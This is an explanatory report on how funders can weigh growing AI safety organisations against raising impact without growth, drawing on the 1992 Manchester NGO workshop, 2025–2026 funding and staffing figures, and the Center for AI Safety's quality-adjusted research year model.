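# Measuring the impact of AI safety work: growing organisations and budgets compared with raising impact without growth

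## What is the difference between growing an organisation and growing its impact?

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Technical research organisations test AI systems for dangerous abilities, study how the systems arrive at their answers, and look for ways to make them behave as their developers intend. Other organisations run courses and fellowships that prepare people for this research. This is a form of field-building, which means bringing people, money or institutions into a field. Policy groups analyse and draft rules for governments and companies, advocacy groups press for such rules in legislatures and in public, and grantmakers fund the other groups. Many organisations do several of these at once.

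An organisation with a growth strategy spends its money on hiring staff and running larger programmes. It can instead keep its staff and budget roughly the same and try to change what governments, companies or other charities do, which is a no-growth strategy. Funders of AI safety face this choice repeatedly, because the field's organisations and budgets have been growing fast. To compare the two strategies, they need to be clear about what each is supposed to produce.

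### Five terms and one example

In one year, an imaginary group trains 30 researchers and briefs a legislature on a bill about AI. Its outputs are what it produces directly, in this case 30 people who have finished the course and one briefing. Its outcomes are the resulting changes in other people's behaviour. Perhaps 20 of the 30 take jobs in safety research, and the legislature adds a clause requiring AI companies to report serious accidents. Both terms are standard in foreign aid evaluation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, defines outcomes in its *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results Based Management* (2002) as the "short-term and medium-term effects of an intervention's outputs". According to the foreword to the second edition, *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), evaluators now use the glossary's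 concepts widely outside aid.

Impact is the effect on the final goal, here a lower risk of serious harm from AI. Nobody can observe that effect directly, because a disaster that doesn't happen leaves no record. Evaluators therefore measure outcomes and connect them to the goal through a theory of change, which states the steps by which an activity should achieve its purpose. Each step can fail, since the 20 researchers may spend their careers on problems that turn out not to matter, and the companies may file accident reports that no regulator reads.

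The counterfactual is what would have happened without the action. If 12 of the 20 would have found research jobs anyway, the course changed eight careers, and reporting 20 would overstate its effect two and a half times. Even eight may be too high, because if employers had a fixed number of posts, some of the eight took places that equally able applicants would have filled. This is called displacement. Similarly, if the committee had already drafted the reporting clause before the briefing, the group changed nothing, although the outcome would look the same from outside as if it had.

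Attribution means deciding how much of a result is due to each contributor, and it remains a problem even for someone who knows what would have happened without each of them. Suppose a legislature passed a safety clause because one group briefed the committee and another ran a public campaign, and neither effort would have been enough alone. Both groups can honestly report that they caused the clause to pass, so a funder who adds up their reports will count the same clause twice.

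In the example, the number of people trained rises with every cohort, while a year of policy work may produce only one meeting. A funder who scored outputs alone would favour the course for a reason unrelated to AI risk. The score would also mislead the funder if it covered only past work, because the effect of a new grant depends on the marginal return, meaning what the next dollar or employee achieves, which may be higher or lower than the average so far.

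### The Manchester workshop of 1992

Development charities were debating in the early 1990s whether to grow or to increase their impact in other ways. In January 1992, Save the Children Fund (UK) and a development institute at the University of Manchester brought together over 80 delegates from charities, governments, aid agencies and universities. *Scaling up NGO impact on development* (Edwards and Hulme, 1992) reports their discussions. NGOs (non-governmental organisations, the usual name for such charities) had become numerous, with about 4,000 in the OECD countries and another ten to twenty thousand in poorer ones, but their effects tended to stay local and to fade. The usual term for fixing this was "scaling up", but delegates preferred "increasing impact" because "scaling up" seemed to imply a bigger organisation or programme.

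The workshop considered four strategies. In the first, a charity works with or inside government to improve public services and policy. Delegates described this as slow, dependent on personal relationships, and prone to stall between a successful pilot and adoption by the wider bureaucracy. A special education project in Bangkok had this problem, partly because the officials who supported it moved on. A charity close to one government may also find the next one hostile.

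In the second strategy, operational expansion, a charity tries to increase its impact directly by taking a programme it judges successful and running it in more places or for more people.

The third is lobbying and advocacy, aimed at causes that no local project can reach, such as terms of trade or national law. Size sometimes helped but was not always necessary. The Voluntary Health Association of India influenced health policy through the extent of its network, while SOS Sahel, a small charity, lobbied from narrow experience in forestry. Edwards and Hulme concluded that charities had influenced individual projects and a few programme themes but had failed to change the underlying attitudes of donors and governments.

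The fourth was supporting local groups and linking them into networks and federations. A study of housing and urban services in Latin America, presented at the workshop, found that the best-performing charities concentrated on bringing in other agencies' money and expertise for community organisations to use, rather than expanding their own direct provision.

Edwards and Hulme reported that delegates agreed on a distinction between strategies in which a charity itself grows and those in which it achieves impact through a transfer to, or a "catalytic effect" on, other organisations. The two have different advantages and disadvantages, they reported, and a single charity may find it difficult to combine them.

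Howes and Sattar drew the distinction most sharply in a paper on the Bangladesh Rural Advancement Committee (BRAC), then a charity with more than 4,500 staff and an annual turnover of around £10 million. They divided its methods of scaling up into additive and multiplicative ones. The additive methods included moving into new districts, adding activities to existing programmes, and building complementary projects, such as a crop store to help farmers sell the produce of a successful agricultural programme. The multiplicative methods included encouraging new development organisations to form and then withdrawing, which would not require BRAC to expand its staff or budget. BRAC had relied on additive methods in the 1980s but had recently turned towards multiplicative ones by the time of the paper.

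At first, "multiplicative" referred fairly narrowly to founding new groups, and delegates discussed it mostly at village level. Robert Chambers, of the Institute of Development Studies at the University of Sussex, pointed to another form, in which some charities recruit and develop capable people who later leave to start their own organisations. This is occasionally deliberate but often accidental. For example, the man who revived Sri Lanka's dormant thrift and credit movement had learned much of his trade at a large national charity.

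AI safety training programmes are hard to classify. Teaching 60 researchers instead of 30 takes roughly twice the teachers and stipends, so the programme itself follows a growth strategy. But if one graduate later founds a research institute, that effect is multiplicative, and its size can't be estimated from the programme's budget.

### The argument over growth

Delegates at Manchester did not agree on whether charities should expand their operations, and many argued that they should not. They feared that a growing charity would lose its advantages over the state: close relations with the people it served, freedom to experiment, and flexibility to adapt to local conditions. They also expected a growing organisation to put internal aims, such as job security and overtaking rival charities, ahead of its development aims. Finally, they feared that international agencies might use large charity-run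 services to justify cutting public ones, which would harm the poor majority whom no charity reached.

Critics of growth could cite one writer's account of how the International Planned Parenthood Foundation went from pioneer to "expensive and lethargic international bureaucracy". They could also cite another writer, who concluded that replication was overrated after years of copying projects from place to place for the organisation Technoserve. Defenders could cite Howes and Sattar, who credited BRAC with "a large measure of success", and a Sri Lankan federation of credit co-operatives, which reported good results from its expansion in the 1980s. Defenders accepted the dangers of growth, but held that a charity was right to expand if it had evidence that its work relieved poverty and the means to reach more people.

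Hodson, formerly of the charity Action Aid, argued instead that disappointing expansions were "more likely to be due to management problems than to strategy failure". He therefore thought a charity should ask how to manage growth before asking whether to abandon it. Billis and Mackeith found some support for this when they interviewed directors and senior managers of British development charities, who described friction between headquarters and field staff and between fundraisers and programme staff, as well as over the relative merits of "growth and no-growth strategies".

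Hodson may well have been right about particular charities, but if expansion regularly strains management, a funder has to count that strain as a drawback of expanding. Telling a bad strategy from bad execution would require comparing well-run expansions with similar charities that stayed small, and the workshop had no such comparison. Edwards and Hulme conceded that information on the results of expansion was limited. Much of the evidence consisted of case studies, several of them written by employees of the organisations described.

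In a chapter of Bebbington, Hickey and Mitlin's *Can NGOs Make a Difference?* (2008), Edwards looked back on the workshop and acknowledged an "implicit bias" among its organisers and most participants, who had tended to regard advocacy and strengthening other institutions as the most effective and least costly ways to scale up. He still thought they were right to worry about growth, and complained that development charities continued to base what they did on size, income and market share. But his admission is a reason to read the case against growth as the considered opinion of practitioners rather than as a finding.

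In the report's formal conclusion, Edwards and Hulme were more cautious than the mood of the meeting. They judged it "simply not feasible" to assume that one optimal strategy exists, because every option faced serious obstacles and charities differed in their abilities and surroundings. But they wrote that some mixes of strategies would work better than others in any given setting, and that charities needed to document and evaluate their results far more carefully if experience was to guide the choice.

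### The same idea in later work

The distinction has remained in use since the workshop, though the terms have changed. Grantmakers for Effective Organizations, an American association of funders, defined scaling as "growth in impact" in the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Smarter Philanthropy for Greater Impact*. The same article discusses Jeff Bradach's question of how an organisation could achieve a hundred times the impact while only doubling in size. Bradach is from the Bridgespan Group, a non-profit consultancy.

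Bridgespan also published the fullest recent survey of attempts to increase impact without matching growth in the organisation. In *A New Look at Strategic Pathways for Solving Social Problems at Scale*, Fisher, Zandt and colleagues (2025) examined the strategies of about 80 organisations in the United States, Asia and Africa and interviewed the leaders of 11. They excluded the expansion of direct services because, they argued, it typically requires a matching increase in size and cost. They sorted the other strategies into eight "pathways". Four in five organisations pursued more than one, most often two.

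| Pathway | Share of organisations | What it calls for, among other things |
|---|---|---|
| Equip other organisations to deliver a solution | 45% | Heavy investment in staff who train and advise |
| Influence governments | 40% | Staff skilled in policy research and drafting |
| Provide shared tools and data | 25% | Technical staff trained in research and analysis |
| Mobilise coalitions | 20% | The ability to convene a field, and channels to reach it |
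| Mobilise movements and communities | 15% | Resources of value to the movement |
| Offer the public a simple, low-cost product | 10% | A public platform and mass marketing |
| Influence businesses | 10% | Staff trained in targeted mass communication |
| Change individual attitudes and norms | 5% | Staff skilled in mass communication and media relations |

These percentages show what organisations choose to do, but not which pathway works best. The sample is also selective, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the organisations receive money from one of three funding collaboratives that Bridgespan has worked with, and almost all had already won substantial grants for their plans to scale, so organisations that tried the same pathways but failed to attract funders are largely missing. Bridgespan reached a conclusion close to Manchester's about which pathway to choose. Announcing the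 review, Bridgespan (2025) quoted Fisher's view that "no single approach is universally best".

### What no-growth strategies cost

The label "no-growth" can mislead, because every pathway takes staff or money, as the right-hand column of the table shows, and some take a great deal. The Tenure Facility, which helps Indigenous and local communities secure rights to their land, follows the movement-building pathway. *Three Questions for Nonprofits That Want to Solve Social Problems at Scale* (Fisher, Zandt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Facility's grants average about $800,000 a year to each organisation. Strengthening others can also require an organisation to grow. The Manchester delegates had heard about the Philippine Rural Reconstruction Movement, which was organising villagers in five districts into councils that would take over local planning. This was as clear an example of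 strengthening others as the workshop had, but the Movement had already found that covering the whole country would entail "vast expansion" of its own staff and funds.

BRAC's later history, which Susan Davis described in the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Transformative Scale Means Crowding In*, shows both kinds of cost. BRAC's schools had 1.1 million children enrolled at $36 a child each year, or about $40 million, and a second million pupils at that rate would cost nearly as much again. BRAC also began by directly running its programme for the very poorest households, which combines cash, training and productive assets. The programme started in 2002 and had helped 1.4 million families by the time Davis wrote, but BRAC also gave the method to anyone interested. From 2006, the Ford Foundation and the Consultative Group to Assist the Poor, a microfinance body, had other organisations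 test it in eight more countries.

The second route spared BRAC the expense of working in those eight countries, but somebody still had to pay for the cash and the assets. A no-growth strategy often moves costs onto other budgets, so a funder who looks only at the originating charity's accounts will underestimate its cost. The second route also did not replace the first. Davis argued that running programmes directly had given BRAC the knowledge and credibility to persuade others, and the charity kept growing. The World Economic Forum's undated profile, *BRAC*, lists over 100,000 employees, more than twenty times the figure at the time of the workshop.

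The strategies differ, then, in whether the organisation has to grow in step with its impact. For the imaginary AI safety group, doubling the intake means roughly doubling the training budget. Its policy staff cost the same whether the reporting clause covers five companies or fifty, though the companies will have compliance costs and the regulator will have enforcement costs. The staff also cost the same if the legislature drops the clause.

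## How fast has AI safety grown, and does extra money still buy as much?

The AI safety field had the equivalent of about 400 full-time employees in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, according to a public count of staff at each organisation. Technical staff doubled from 300 to 600, while staff in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work rose from 100 to 500. Grants have since grown faster than that, and Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 may bring in far more money. Whether a funder should pay for further growth depends partly on whether the next dollar will buy as much as earlier ones did.

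### People

The compiler of the 2025 figures found AI safety organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. The list has 70 technical organisations and 45 non-technical ones. An exponential curve fits the technical data from 2010 to 2025 best, with the number of organisations growing by 24% a year and their staff by 21%. The new list has 620 full-time equivalent technical staff, compared with the 484 that the compiler had predicted for 2025 using a curve from 2022. A straight line fits the data for non-technical organisations well, although growth sped up around 2023.

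A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that these figures measure how many people work at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. They leave out many Chinese groups, as well as academics who study the same problems without using the label. The researcher's own centre is listed with 10 FTEs, but its technical staff numbered closer to 18. The compiler agreed with the main objection. The list also overcounts in places. It includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but an employee there guessed that only about a quarter of its work bore on the risks of advanced AI. Apart Research, which runs research events and fellowships, appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

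Errors of this kind probably varied from year to year, which makes them matter more for the growth rate than constant errors would. About 290 of the 489 people on the non-technical list work at organisations that already existed in 2022, when the estimate for all non-technical work was 100 people. Those organisations may have tripled in size, but the 2022 estimate more likely missed some of them. The rise from 100 to 500 therefore probably overstates how fast this part of the field grew.

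The other 195 or so work at bodies founded since 2023, including 85 at three government offices: the UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If a charity helped persuade a government to open such an office, it added government-paid staff to the field without hiring anyone, and a headcount can't separate that effect from ordinary growth.

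### Grants

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November 2026, is the most detailed public record of AI safety funding. Manifund is an online platform where donors choose AI safety projects to fund. The bulletin lists what 13 funders gave in 2025 and what they are likely to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
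|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | The funder's forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target the funder has since taken off its website |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | The most it plans to give, to all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 | The funder's plan; it had raised over 60 by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Its main grant round |
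| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected total of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Projected from grants made by 1 November |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | about 10 | Estimated from a pledge covering several years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Projected from grants made by 1 November |
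| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Manifund's estimate |

The columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, which would be more than a threefold rise in a year. The 2026 total is much less certain, because about $650 million of it consists of targets, plans or estimates for four funders: the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis. In June the OpenAI Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI, but by November it had not published a list of them.

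Some money also appears in more than one row. Manifund gives the example of Coefficient Giving, which supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants. Another example is Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who provides most of Coefficient's money with his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2026 he also supplied $29 million of the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn had financed until then. Tallinn supplied $34 million, about as much as the fund gave in all of 2025, so nearly all of the fund's growth came from a donor whose money was already in the field. Both men are also paying into Lightcone Commons, a new platform for distributing grants. Manifund judges that such repeats don't substantially change the overall picture.

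Coefficient (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, and its $1 billion appears to be for AI alone. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It counts biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far that year. Manifund's profile of the funder instead describes the $1 billion as going to catastrophic risks in general, which would include pandemics. The $351 million is a better starting point for comparison than Manifund's $409 million, which includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks more broadly.

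Even so, Coefficient's figures are hard to reconcile. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected it to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026, about half of it to global health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That leaves about $1 billion for AI, biosecurity, farm animal welfare and everything else, yet Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety in August alone. Berger may have rounded his figure, or he may have given it before some of the summer's grants were made.

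Coefficient's commitments can also cover several years of spending. Its $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, covers three years, and its more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, covers two. If many of the large 2026 grants run for several years, recipients' annual budgets will rise more slowly than Coefficient's commitments.

Some of the extra money will go to things other than hiring. Coefficient has encouraged the groups it funds to ask for more computing power and for higher salaries, so that they can compete for talented staff. Higher pay may attract researchers who would otherwise have gone to AI companies. But if it mostly goes to people who would have done the work anyway, it will raise the field's costs without increasing its output. Nobody has published a headcount for 2026, so it isn't yet possible to compare the growth in staff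 with the growth in grants.

### Pledges after Anthropic's listing

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, first sold shares to the public on 18 November 2026, at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, and many employees have also made pledges. These sums are so large that people can easily mistake them for money the field already has.

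*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sorts the promises by how firm they are. The firmest is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, to which the company has already transferred 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. But Anthropic has not announced when the fund will start paying out. At $95 a share, employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion, and the company's promise to match those gifts could add $53 billion. Most of these shares can't be sold for up to 180 days after the listing. Many may then go into donor-advised funds, which let donors claim a tax deduction immediately and choose the charities later, with no deadline.

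The co-founders' pledges were worth $112 billion at the listing price, but they are the least certain. Anthropic describes them in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the co-founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. They may have to wait up to a year before selling most of their shares.

Anthropic has paid out or committed far smaller sums. Canelakes lists $200 million for research on AI and jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that helps charities use AI, $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area, and $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Only the last is clearly AI safety work. No public document states what share of the pledged money will go to AI safety, and Anthropic's employees could give to many other causes. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) mentions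 global health and animal welfare charities that hope to receive some of it.

Estimates of the yearly flow are even more speculative. In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. Assuming a payout of 10% a year, she arrived at $37 billion a year for all causes. The pledges are evidence that much more money may become available, but a funder shouldn't add them to the $1.85 billion in the table.

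### Average and marginal returns

Suppose the imaginary training group from the previous section spends $3 million on a course for 30 people and changes eight careers, at an average cost of $375,000 each. It then spends another $3 million to admit the next 30 applicants, who are less promising, and changes four more. The average across all 60 people is $500,000 per changed career, which still looks reasonable, but the four extra changes cost $750,000 each. This is the marginal cost, but organisations usually report the average.

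Returns diminish in this way whenever a funder takes the best opportunities first. A simple way to model it is to assume that value grows with the logarithm of spending:

V = k ln(x)

Here x is the amount spent, V is the value produced, and k is a constant that reflects how good the available opportunities are. The value of the next dollar is the slope of this curve, k/x, so it halves when spending doubles. The grants of Coefficient's technical AI safety team rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. On a logarithmic curve, the next dollar at $140 million is worth 40/140, or 29%, of the next dollar at $40 million. On average, each dollar of the added $100 million would have bought about half as much as the next dollar at $40 million. To gain the same amount of value again, the team would have to multiply its spending by another 3.5, to $490 million.

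These numbers depend heavily on the assumed curve. If value grew with the square root of spending instead, the next dollar at $140 million would still be worth 53% of its earlier value. Returns can even increase for a time, for example when a young organisation has to pay for an office and a finance system before it can do much research. The logarithm is a reasonable default for a funder without data, but it can't show whether AI safety grants have become less effective.

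Julian Hazell, who worked for two and a half years as a grantmaker on Coefficient's AI governance team, reported that the distribution of impact per dollar in the technical team's grants "stayed about the same" over the same growth from $40 million to $140 million. This conflicts with the logarithmic model. If he is right, spending 3.5 times as much produced about 3.5 times the impact.

His claim is compatible with diminishing returns if the team had too few people in 2024 to reach all the good opportunities. The logarithmic curve applies to a funder who can see every proposal and funds the best ones first. But if there were 100 equally good proposals and each investigator had time to examine only 20, three investigators could examine 60, and the second and third would find grants as good as the first did. Returns would start to fall only once the good proposals ran out. The technical team's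 history fits this account fairly well, since its staff tripled while its grants grew by a factor of 3.5. Coefficient has also admitted that it spent too slowly on technical safety in 2024, partly because it struggled to hire senior people.

The opportunities may also have improved. New organisations had opened, and older ones had gained experienced staff who could make use of larger budgets. Better opportunities mean a larger k in the formula. For the next dollar to be worth as much at $140 million as it had been at $40 million, k would have had to grow to 3.5 times its size, which is a lot for one year. A smaller improvement could still have offset part of the fall.

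But Hazell was describing grants made by his own employer. Coefficient has not published the impact estimates behind his statement, so outsiders can't check them, and most of the grants were at most two years old, too recent to judge the value of much of the research. The people rating the projects had also chosen to fund them, so they would tend to rate them well. The claim is useful evidence that Coefficient's staff did not notice a steep decline, and they were in the best position to notice one. It can't show how much the last few million dollars achieved, or what happened as Coefficient's total AI grants grew from $351 million to over $1 billion.

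The value of an extra dollar also depends on who gives it. Coefficient has estimated that the AI safety grants it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal grant made with Moskovitz and Tuna's money. The couple's foundation can't easily fund some kinds of work, such as lobbying, which leaves good opportunities for other donors.

### The shortage of grantmakers

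Staff time may still limit grantmaking, as it may have in 2024. Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide do serious evaluation of AI safety grants. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), he argued that the field was passing up good grants because it had too few people to evaluate them.

Coefficient made the same case that May, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). It told applicants that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. If it hired one person fewer, that money would usually "just sit in an account for another year". If so, giving Coefficient more money would achieve very little in the short run, while hiring another capable employee would make a large difference.

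The writer Scott Alexander, who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that the shortage could be so severe. He named five established organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. He also pointed out that the fund hires people part-time to study applicants for a month or two, then moves millions of dollars based on their judgement. He argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop doing it.

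In its reply, Coefficient gave several reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. Some groups want to depend less on Coefficient, some had room for a larger budget only after their last grant, and some are waiting for someone to examine their case. But Coefficient also allowed that a group might have uses for money that would do some good but fall below its bar "on the current margin". Coefficient thus conceded part of Alexander's point. Money can be spent quickly on known organisations, and at least some of it would do less good there than Coefficient's usual grants, as diminishing returns would predict.

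The rest of the reply was about a different kind of grant. Coefficient had been moving from responding to applications towards deciding what the field lacked and finding someone to start it, because nobody had sent in good applications to fill many of the gaps. Its example was a credible public scorecard for AI companies. These grants take far more staff time per dollar, so the impact per dollar may have held steady while the impact per hour of a grantmaker's time fell.

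More grantmakers would not remove every limit, because people able to found and lead new organisations are also scarce, according to a footnote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Coefficient thinks it can find more of these people by spending more time searching. In September 2026 it launched *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for people to start AI safety organisations, with a list of projects it would like to see. According to Manifund, the sums on offer are $200,000 to $2 million for an idea at the earliest stage, up to $20 million for a young organisation, and from $20 million to over $200 million for a large one. Tailwind is an attempt to raise k in the formula, so that better projects are available for each further dollar. It is too recent to have results.

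Coefficient has also tried to make each grantmaker faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute that will bring top mathematicians into AI safety. That is a sharp change if *What's wrong with grantmaking?* is right that its evaluations regularly took months. Shorter investigations let the same staff spend more, but they also make weak proposals more likely to be funded. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Lightcone Commons founder Oliver Habryka wrote that applicants have every reason to oversell themselves and that it is often very hard to tell how much more money an organisation could use.

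Fast growth can strain funders too, as it strained the development charities at Manchester. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute between $14 million and $28 million in its main round of 2026, but recommended $63 million. The head of the company that runs the process admitted in September that it had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. Some applications that evaluators had recommended never received money through the company. Hodson's distinction between a bad strategy and bad management applies here too, since the fund's difficulties don't show that its extra grants were worse.

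Small AI safety projects can be short of money. A new programme called grantmaking.ai had $1 million to give in the summer of 2026 and received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but it funded only 33 projects, with an average of about $30,000 each. Extra money could have gone straight to projects that reviewers had already endorsed. However, reviewers who know that money is limited may endorse projects freely, and Coefficient might not have judged the same projects worth funding.

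Most of the evidence for the grantmaker shortage comes from people who were trying to recruit grantmakers. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, warns that much of the new money might take years to spend, and discloses that Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder. Coefficient wrote in September that staff time was its main constraint and that it was hiring aggressively, but Manifund found no vacancies on its careers page in mid-October, though Coefficient may have been between rounds of hiring. The shortage was probably real in 2024 and 2025, when the technical team's grants rose almost in step with its staff. It is less clear how severe the shortage still was by late 2026, because Coefficient had by then hired more people, simplified its approvals and begun making much larger grants.

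### Larger fields of research

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, found reasons to doubt that a field with more researchers makes faster progress, which a funder might expect even if each new researcher adds a little less than the last. They analysed citations among about 90 million papers in 241 subjects, comparing years when a subject produced few papers with years when it produced many.

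In the busier years, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already well known, and the list of most-cited work changed less. A new paper was less likely ever to become highly cited or to draw attention away from existing work. Chu and Evans suggested that researchers facing too many new papers have no time to absorb unfamiliar ideas, so they fall back on well-known work. They also suggested that when many new ideas compete at once, few get enough attention to develop.

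The result concerns much larger fields than AI safety. Slow turnover among the most-cited papers is also an imperfect sign of slow progress, because researchers in a mature field may have good reason to keep citing the same foundational work. With about 600 technical staff in 2025, AI safety may still be small enough for additional researchers to help each other more than they crowd each other out. But many of them publish in machine learning, where their papers compete for attention in one of the largest research fields. The finding gives funders a reason to check whether new groups are trying new approaches, since the number of papers would rise either way.

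### The collapse of FTX

Growth can also reverse. In February 2022 the founder of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and several colleagues launched the Future Fund, a grantmaker for which AI safety was a priority. It committed more than $100 million within months. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its promises. FTX's bankruptcy managers later recovered money from some grantees.

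People had left other jobs to start AI safety organisations while the new money seemed secure. As one participant remembers it, funding then fell back to about its earlier level, but many more people were seeking it, so a project had to be considerably better than before to get a grant. Nobody has published a count of how many people this affected. An evaluation in the summer of 2022 would have recorded their new organisations as growth, but could not have shown how many could survive the loss of one donor.

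The money expected from Anthropic has a different source, and nothing suggests fraud, but it also depends on the price of a single asset. The estimated value of the Public Benefit Fund and the employees' gifts, with the company's match, fell from $156 billion to $144 billion within days of the listing as the shares dropped. That $12 billion loss is more than six times Manifund's total for 2026. TNW points out that much of this money would pay for independent scrutiny of AI companies, but would shrink if their share prices fell, whether or not their systems had become any safer.

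Coefficient is expanding partly in anticipation of this money. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so a grant made now is worth more than the same grant in two years, and that a larger field will be better able to use new donations. It also acknowledges that nobody knows how much will come or when. Grants that run for several years, like Epoch's, partly protect an organisation from a delay. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, and when its grant ends it will need to raise about three times its old budget each year to keep its new staff.

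## How is the output of research and training programmes scored?

Before paying for a programme to grow, a funder would like to know how much it already produces. The most detailed attempt to measure this in AI safety dates from 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, modelled several programmes for students. It measured research in a unit called the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), because it thought that estimating each programme's effect on the risk of catastrophe would require strong assumptions about how research changes that risk.

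### The quality-adjusted research year

One QARY is 2,000 hours of work by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, working today at peak productivity on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them. Other research counts for more or less than this. For example, an hour's work by someone of ability 2 is worth two hours by an average researcher.

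The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) multiplies seven quantities for each year of a participant's career and adds up the years:

QARYs per participant = sum over 60 years of (research time × role × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI)

A research scientist role is worth 1, a professor role 10, and an engineer or PhD student role 0.1. Each value is multiplied by a participant's chance of reaching that role, and the results are added up across participants. The programme's benefit is this total minus the total for the same people without the programme. Dividing the benefit by the programme's cost gives a score in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) per $1 million.

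The Center starts with an imaginary programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. They graduate in two years, and each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and working for the next 58 years. The programme would lead them to work on adversarial robustness instead of topics that hardly matter for safety, which count as zero. Each student therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, and all ten add 11.6. Dividing by $0.2 million gives 58 QARYs per $1 million.

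This simple version gives research done 50 years from now the same value as research done today. The full model reduces that value by 20% for every year of delay, because the Center expects early researchers to have more influence on a young field. In the example, that discount alone would cut the score from 58 to about 2.9.

The Center applied the model to four programmes. The first, the Atlas Fellowship, gave selected high-school students a scholarship and a ten-day residential course. The second was a summer course in machine learning safety for undergraduates, which the Center had run and later discontinued. The third was a student group at a leading university, and the fourth paid stipends to undergraduates who worked on safety research. The table shows how the scores, in QARYs per $1 million, changed as the Center added more factors.

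| Programme | Budget | Cost and number of students only | Adding career prospects and roles | Adding ability and relevance | Adding productivity, leaving AI and time discount (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |
| Safety course | $330,000 | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| University group | $350,000 | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |

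The stipends score about 72 times as high as Atlas, and much of the gap comes from cost. The figures imply that Atlas spent roughly $80,000 per student and the stipend programme about $2,000. That difference alone puts the stipends 37 times ahead, before any estimate of the effect on students' careers. A funder can check the cost per student against a programme's accounts.

The programme that scored 340 spent $50,000 on about 24 students. To earn the same score on $1 million, it would have to find about 480 equally promising students. The Center warned that programmes might rank differently at other budgets. All four programmes are growth strategies as defined earlier, because each spent between 81% and 98% of its budget on costs that rise with the number of students.

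### Data and judgement in the model

Budgets and student numbers were based on recent runs of the programmes, but most of the other inputs were opinions. The Center for AI Safety surveyed people who work on such programmes and combined their answers with its staff's views. It described the results as "first-pass guesses", mostly made after "a short moment of thought" and then adjusted for consistency. Such a survey records what practitioners believe about students' chances rather than what happened to the students. Atlas's organisers were too busy to comment on the inputs, so the Center leaned towards optimism where it was very unsure, but Atlas still came last.

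Relevance has the largest effect on the scores. The Center acknowledged that a programme's final score could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views about which research matters. It also tested smaller changes in costs, job prospects and the value of different roles. Almost all of these moved the scores by a factor of less than about three, and changing job prospects raised or lowered them by a factor of only about 1.3.

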